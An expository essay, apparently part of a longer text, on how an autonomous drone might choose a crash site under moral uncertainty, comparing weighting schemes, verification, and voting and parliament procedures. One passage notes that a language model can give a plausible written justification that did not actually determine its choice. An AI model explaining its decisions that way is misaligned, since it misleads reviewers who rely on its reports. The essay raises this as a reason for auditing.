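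### What reviewers can check

Each design makes some mistakes easier to find than others.

| Design | What a reviewer can see | What a reviewer may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The weights and the total costs | Which losses make up a total, and what *E* covers |
| Strict priority | The order of the claims | How small a human risk can outweigh a barn or a fen |
| Limit, then weighted sum | The limit and the weights | The jump at the limit |
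| Separate losses | What each site stands to lose | How the drone will make the final choice |
| Value-based argumentation | Which conclusions depend on the order of values | Numbers and probabilities |
| Annotated decision tree | The reasons for each branch | Priorities that come from the order of the questions |

Written rules have an advantage over behaviour that a machine has learned from examples because, according to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), engineers can verify explicit rules before anyone uses the system. The difficulty is connecting the rules to what the sensors detect. To apply the rule "Do not harm animals", for example, somebody has to decide how much confidence to require before the drone treats a warm patch as a pig.

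Dennis and colleagues tested their aircraft program with model checking, which explores every state a model of the system can reach. In a scenario with another aircraft on a collision course, they proved that if the program chose a plan that violated a concern, every untried alternative violated one at least as serious. Checking each property took less than half a minute. The proof shows that the program follows its ranking of concerns, but the ranking itself could still be wrong.

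People can agree with every value in a program and still not foresee what it will do. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that was meant to turn on the lights and evacuate people during a fire at night. The developers gave having the lights on a small negative value, because it uses electricity, and gave people's safety a large positive one. The program followed the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. Because having the lights on counted as a bad effect, the program did not evacuate the house.

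Nobody approving that program would have objected to a small cost for electricity. Dennis and Fisher conclude that approval from the people affected is not enough and that developers should also test specific scenarios. For an aircraft making an emergency landing, they checked that it would land on a public road only if no empty field was available.

Designers could test the falling drone in the same way. Adding a pig to the barn should never make the drone more likely to choose the barn as its crash site. Designers should also test a one-in-a-million risk to a person, which would reveal the problem with strict priority before a drone destroyed a fen to avoid so small a risk.

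Some systems output explanations in ordinary language. *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site* describes written justifications that people can audit. These are easier to read than a list of weights, but a language model can generate a plausible reason that didn't determine its answer. Reviewers should therefore also change the facts, for example by removing the fen from the map, and check whether the choice changes as the explanation implies.

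### When a person should decide

People should choose the weights, limits and maps before the drone flies, when those affected can still object. Choosing *w* and *E* also requires them to take a position on rival moral theories, which they cannot do from the drone's data alone. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that later learns new priorities from its users could test itself against standard scenarios and flag any preferences that seem contrary to ordinary ethics. A person could then decide whether to accept the change.

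Whether the drone should ask an operator during an emergency depends on how much time is left. An operator who sees an alert 20 seconds before impact may not be able to study three sites and send a command. If a failing battery will last another five minutes, the drone has time to ask, but it should still have a default ready in case the operator doesn't answer or the radio link fails.

It is more useful for the drone to ask an operator for help when it is unsure about something that would make a large difference. If the camera shows a small figure by the barn door, an operator may be able to tell whether it is a piglet or a child. Help often matters least when the totals are close. If the harm totals are 12 for the footpath and 15 for the fen, choosing the wrong one adds only 3 by the designer's own weights, and an operator is unlikely to think of a better value for *E* in a few seconds.

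## Choosing when it is uncertain which moral theory is right

The weights *w* and *E* compare losses within one moral theory. Different theories imply different weights, and a designer may be unsure which theory is right. She can express this uncertainty by giving each theory a credence, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely she thinks it is to be true.

Suppose she takes three theories seriously. Each has its own scale for how bad the three crashes are, from 0 for the least bad to 100 for the worst, so a score of 0 doesn't mean a crash would do no harm.

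| Theory | Credence | Footpath | Barn | Fen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-first | 0.40 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Sentientist, with *w* at 0.1 | 0.35 | 67 | 100 | 0 |
| Ecocentric | 0.25 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Expected score | | 68 | 43 | 25 |

The sentientist's scores come from expected losses of 12 human life-years on the footpath and 18 in the barn. The credences and the other scores are invented.

### Following the most credible theory

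The simplest procedure, My Favourite Theory, is to act on whichever theory has the highest credence. Here that is the human-first view, so the drone should hit the fen. The designer never has to compare one theory's scores with another's.

But the verdict depends on how she counts theories. Suppose she notices that her human-first view comes in two versions, each with a credence of 0.20, and that she splits her credence in sentientism evenly between versions with *w* at 0.1 and at 0.11. Ecocentrism, at 0.25, is now her favourite theory, so the drone should hit the barn, even though she is still 75 per cent confident that the fen is the least bad place to crash.

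Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman replied that two theories count as one if the person choosing is certain they will never disagree about a case she faces. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, object that hardly anyone would then have much credence in any single theory. Their example is Tracy, who has a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. All 98 versions recommend the same option, but Tracy would have to follow utilitarianism because it is the single theory in which she has the most credence.

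She could instead choose the option most likely to be permissible, which avoids the counting problem. In the drone's case that is the fen, with a probability of 0.75. But this procedure ignores how wrong each option would be if it were impermissible. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Susan, who has one dose of medicine for a human and a chimpanzee and is evenly split on whether the chimpanzee's welfare matters. They think she should divide the dose, which would be slightly wrong on both views, because giving all of it to either patient might be extremely wrong.

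### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

A theory's choiceworthiness scores measure how strongly it favours each option. MacAskill and colleagues argue that when we can compare these scores across theories, we should multiply each score by the credence in its theory, add the results and choose the option with the highest total. The table scores badness instead, so the drone should choose the option with the lowest total. For the footpath the sum is 0.40 × 100 + 0.35 × 67 + 0.25 × 20, or about 68. The fen has the lowest total, at 25.

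This procedure can also choose an option that no theory ranks first. If the designer dropped the human-first view and split her credence evenly between the other two, the footpath would score 43.5, and the barn and the fen 50 each. The drone should then stay on course towards the walker, although the sentientist would prefer to hit the fen, and the ecocentrist the barn. This is the same kind of hedge as dividing the medicine, but it is harder to accept when it leaves a person in danger.

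Expected choiceworthiness treats doubt about morality like doubt about facts. MacAskill and colleagues argue that a person can assign probabilities to moral theories even if each theory is simply true or false. They give the example of the thousandth decimal digit of pi, which is also not a matter of chance. A person who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is seven.

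They also describe Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She would refuse if chickens were persons in the morally relevant sense. She is unsure whether they are, and she can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes someone a person. It would be odd if she had to find out which before deciding. Similarly, a designer who is unsure about *w* may be unsure how much pigs feel, how much their feelings matter, or both.

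### Comparing what is at stake

The choice to hit the fen depends on treating the ecocentrist's 100 as equal to everyone else's. If we multiply all the ecocentric scores by any factor above 1.72, the fen's total rises above the barn's 43 and the drone should hit the barn. Nothing in ecocentrism rules out this rescaling. A theory can imply that one gap between options is five times another, but multiplying all its scores by the same factor leaves that ratio unchanged.

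Finding a case on which two theories agree is not enough to match their scales, because the exchange rate between their units depends on the case chosen. MacAskill and colleagues show this with utilitarians and prioritarians, who agree that saving two people who are exactly alike is twice as good as saving one. Suppose a drug would give each person nine more years, and a prioritarian measures the value of a life by the square root of its length. If the people are 16, saving one more of them adds 9 units for the utilitarian and 1 for the prioritarian, a rate of 9 to 1. If they are 64, it adds 9 and about 0.54, a rate of about 17 to 1.

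Ted Lockhart proposed treating each theory's best option as equally good and each theory's worst option as equally bad. The table already does this, because every row runs from 0 to 100. Andrew Sepielli called the choice arbitrary, since we could just as well equalise the gap between the average option and the best one, or between the average and the worst. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how widely a theory's scores spread around their average, because they argue that this best gives each theory influence in proportion to its credence. All four methods send the drone into the fen.

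Sepielli also pointed out that a theory, unlike a person, can't be treated unfairly. MacAskill and colleagues reply that where there is no fact about how two theories' stakes compare, we still need a method that doesn't favour either. They illustrate the danger of bias with two forms of utilitarianism, one concerned with total welfare and the other with average welfare. The total view will decide almost every real question about population if we match the two theories' scales in a world with one inhabitant, and the average view will if we match them in a world with vastly more people than ours.

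However, neutrality has a drawback. An ecocentrist may believe that losing a rare fen is graver than anything at stake on the footpath according to the human-first view. Equalising the scales stops that belief from affecting the result without showing that it is false.

The verdict can also change when the drone detects another site. Suppose it could reach a crowded football ground, where the expected loss would be 120 human life-years, and a crash there scores 40 under ecocentrism. Under the other two theories, this is now the worst option and ten times as bad as the footpath, so their scores for the earlier sites shrink.

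| Theory | Footpath | Barn | Fen | Football ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-first | 10 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Sentientist | 10 | 15 | 0 | 100 |
| Ecocentric | 20 | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Expected score | 12.5 | 6 | 25 | 85 |

The drone should now hit the barn, even though all three theories agree that hitting the football ground is worse than hitting it. Equalising the variance gives the same result. A designer can avoid this by fixing each theory's scale in advance over a wide range of emergencies, but she then has to decide which emergencies to include.

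Some theories are easier to compare than others. The designer could measure losses in human life-years under both the human-first and sentientist views, and combine the two before dealing with ecocentrism. If the loss under the human-first view is 12 life-years for the footpath and 2.4 for the barn, the combined theory, with a credence of 0.75, gives the footpath a score of 100, the barn 81 and the fen 0. The fen is still the best place to crash, but the ecocentric scores would have to rise by a factor of about 2.4, instead of 1.72, to change that. The result therefore depends partly on which theories she groups together.

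### When a theory with huge stakes takes over

If there is no limit on the scores a theory can assign, an improbable theory can dominate the decision. Suppose the designer adds a view, with a credence of 0.001, on which the fen scores 20,000 and the other sites 0. This raises the fen's total by 20, to about 45, so the drone should hit the barn. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human, and someone with almost no credence in that theory might still have to organise her life around it.

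Putting every theory on the same scale prevents this, because no score can exceed 100. But it also reduces the influence of theories that imply high stakes for good reasons. A designer who gives a credence of 0.05 to the view that pigs matter as much as people might reasonably want that view to count for more when the barn holds 20,000 pigs than when it holds one.

### Voting among theories

Some moral theories only rank options. MacAskill and colleagues read Kant as saying that murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone, but not by how much. For such theories, they recommend the Borda rule from voting theory. Under each theory, an option gains one point for every option it beats and loses one for every option that beats it. We then multiply each option's points under a theory by our credence in that theory, and add up the results across theories.

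For the three original sites, the fen gets 2 points from both the human-first view and the sentientist and −2 from the ecocentrist, for a weighted total of 0.80 + 0.70 − 0.50 = 1. The barn's total is −0.2 and the footpath's is −0.8, so the drone should hit the fen. Multiplying the ecocentrist's scores by a million would make no difference.

Many voting theorists prefer rules that always elect an option if it beats every other option head-to-head. The fen would also win under those rules, since it beats each rival by 0.75 to 0.25. MacAskill and colleagues reject them because they can respond perversely to new arguments. In one example, a military commander must choose among four plans and is unsure which of five moral theories is right. When her credence in one theory rises from 1/16 to 1/4, such a rule switches to a plan that ranks lower on that theory than the previous winner. The Borda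 rule can't do this, but it ignores information when theories provide meaningful scores. The barn gets the same number of points under the human-first view whether that crash scores 20 or 99.

### A moral parliament

Nick Bostrom suggested that a person who is unsure about morality should imagine a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be right. In the drone's case, the human-first view would have 40 delegates, the sentientist view 35 and the ecocentrist view 25. The delegates can bargain and propose new options before they vote.

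Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates should believe that a lottery will settle the vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. This gives the majority a reason to bargain with the minority. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so there is no danger of acting on an option that almost nobody supported. Real politicians would soon notice that the lottery never takes place, but the delegates can keep believing in it because they are imaginary.

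With only the three original sites, the delegates would expect a 0.75 chance that the fen is chosen and a 0.25 chance that the barn is. Suppose someone proposes a fourth site, the edge of the fen, where a crash has a 0.05 chance of destroying the fen and a 0.01 chance of killing a birdwatcher with 40 years to live. Scaled in proportion to the scores in the first table, this site's scores under the three theories are about 3, 2 and 11.

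| Delegates | Expected badness of the lottery | Badness of the fen's edge |
|---|---|---|
| Human-first | 5 | 3 |
| Sentientist | 25 | 2 |
| Ecocentric | 75 | 11 |

All 100 delegates would do better by voting for the edge. The edge would also have the highest expected choiceworthiness, with a total of about 5. A drone following the most credible theory would still choose the middle of the fen, to spare the birdwatcher a 1 per cent risk.

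Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament is better than expected choiceworthiness at finding compromises. Suppose one option scores 0 on one theory and 100 on another, a second option scores the reverse, and a compromise scores 55 on both. Whatever the credences, one of the extremes has an expected score of 50 or less, so expected choiceworthiness never picks the compromise. But it is doubtful that their parliament would pick it. With equal numbers of delegates, each side expects an average of 50 from the lottery, and so would turn down a certain 55. Delegates would accept the compromise only if they disliked risk or followed a different voting rule.

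A parliament that meets separately for each decision can also contradict itself. If three theories each have a third of the seats and rank the sites differently, one majority may prefer the barn to the fen, another may prefer the fen to the footpath, and a third may prefer the footpath to the barn. Considering many decisions together reduces this problem and gives minorities more to trade. For example, the ecocentrists might accept the fen as an emergency site if the company agreed to keep its usual routes away from wetlands. But a parliament that considered every future flight at once would be too complicated to simulate.

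People may not need to choose one moral theory when they can divide what they are deciding about. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss splitting charitable donations in proportion to one's credence in each theory, and observe that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. A drone can't divide a crash among several sites, but its owner could divide a safety budget among warning signs on the footpath, a reinforced barn roof and a survey of the fen.

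### Training a machine under moral uncertainty

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, turned some of these procedures into software. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to prefer those that lead to higher rewards. Ecoffet and Lehman gave each moral theory its own reward function and tested two ways of combining them:

- In Nash voting, each theory has a budget of votes to spend for or against actions during an episode and learns to spend it in its own interest. The program scales the votes by credence.
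- In variance voting, the program estimates how good each action's eventual results would be on each theory. It divides these estimates by the theory's typical spread across the situations the program might face, and then weights them by credence. A theory can therefore still have more influence when it has more than usual at stake.

The test environments were small grids in which a trolley moved one square at a time. The two theories were a simple utilitarianism, which counted everyone who was harmed, and a simple deontology, which counted only harms that the program caused.

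In the first test, the program could divert the trolley from a group of people to one bystander. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence won regardless of the group's size, because neither theory could gain by saving votes. When each episode contained two such dilemmas, and the number of people endangered in the second was unknown in advance, the theories began saving votes for larger groups. Variance voting took group size into account even when there was only one dilemma.

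The second test added a compromise option, diverting the trolley towards two people. This scored −2 under utilitarianism and −1 under deontology. Pushing a large man onto the track scored −1 under utilitarianism and −4 under deontology. Doing nothing scored minus the number of people in the trolley's path under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology. Apart from minor glitches, Nash voting never diverted the trolley, but variance voting did when the credences in the two theories were similar.

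Variance voting did worse when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that would harm a huge number of people. Neither theory ever favored this action, but its presence often changed the program's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The football ground changes the drone's choice for the same reason. Adding the doomsday action did not affect Nash voting.

Better programming may not remove these faults. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, any non-random voting rule that always respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant alternatives must let one voter dictate the result. Ecoffet and Lehman conclude that the best method may depend on the task. They also trained programs on many credences, so a designer could change the credences later without retraining. A drone company could use this to show people how the drone's choices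 would change with the credences. But the researchers supplied the moral scores by hand, and the experiments don't show that a program could recognise harm outside a grid.

### Newer work on planning and context

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes software that plans a series of actions under several moral theories. In its running example, stealing insulin is best under utilitarianism, while waiting is best under a theory with an absolute rule. Users can rank some theories above others and leave the rest tied. If they gave the human-first view strict priority, the drone would act as if that view were certain, even though its credence is only 0.40. If the theories are tied, the planner needs another way to choose.

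In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue that credences in moral theories should depend on the situation. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital during a blockade. It can save either one unconscious patient or a stock of insulin that dozens of people may need. The utilitarian case for the insulin depends on how long the blockade will last, which the robot has little time or computing power to predict. Szabo and Modgil therefore give utilitarianism less weight when the robot evaluates saving the insulin, but not when it evaluates saving the patient.

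Changing the weights for one action at a time can lead the drone to choose an action that every theory ranks as worse. Suppose two theories have equal credence, and lower scores are better. One scores the barn 20 and the fen 10, and the other scores them 100 and 90, so hitting the fen is better under both. If the second theory's weight falls to 0.1 for the barn only, the barn scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28, while the fen still scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 50. The drone should then hit the barn. Szabo and Modgil accept that their method can produce this result, and they compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

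For the drone, a simpler solution would be to adjust the predictions and leave the credences in the moral theories unchanged. If the habitat map is unreliable, the designer should be less sure that a crash would destroy a rare fen, but the map's unreliability is no reason to think ecocentrism less likely to be true.

### Whether the regress ends

The designer may also doubt which procedure is right, and then doubt how to choose between procedures. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that she should move up a level until she reaches a question she isn't uncertain about. Real people eventually reach one, if only because they haven't thought about the level above it. Someone who was uncertain at every level would get no answer. MacAskill and colleagues add that this problem isn't specific to moral uncertainty, since anyone who tries to choose rationally can doubt what makes a choice rational.

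The designer can check whether the procedures agree. With the original credences and scores, the drone goes into the fen whether she follows the most credible theory, expected choiceworthiness, the Borda rule or the parliament. She can therefore act without choosing among these procedures, although a different scale for ecocentrism would make them disagree.

### Who may set the credences

All these procedures need credences, and small changes to them can matter. If credence in ecocentrism rose from 0.25 to 0.37 and the other two credences shrank in proportion, a drone maximizing expected choiceworthiness would fly into the barn. Few people could say which of the two numbers better describes their beliefs. A company that wanted to protect the fen could pick the higher one and present the result as an impartial calculation.

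Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, hold that what we ought to do depends on what is actually right, not on how likely we think each moral theory is. Their view is a fair warning that careful calculation can't make up for unreasonable credences, but it doesn't help a designer who doesn't know which theory is right. MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone is no excuse, since Hitler would be to blame even if he was certain he was right. They think Susan deserves credit because she considered the evidence and arguments before hedging.

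Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that credences could come from the designer's beliefs or from a survey of the people with a stake in the decision. But if 40 per cent of people hold the human-first view, it doesn't necessarily have a 0.40 chance of being true. LaCroix also cites Etienne's point that people's opinions about dilemmas may change a lot over time, so survey-based credences could soon be out of date.

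The results can still show how much support each view has, which matters if the aim is to decide fairly among people who disagree. The people who live beneath the drones have a stronger claim than the company to choose who faces the danger. But if they voted directly on where drones should crash, the pigs would have no vote, and a majority might choose a path that only a few people use.

To combine the two approaches, residents could first set limits, such as the greatest risk that any walker may face. The company could publish its credences and show how the result changes with different ones. Residents could then object to a specific number or demand a different route.
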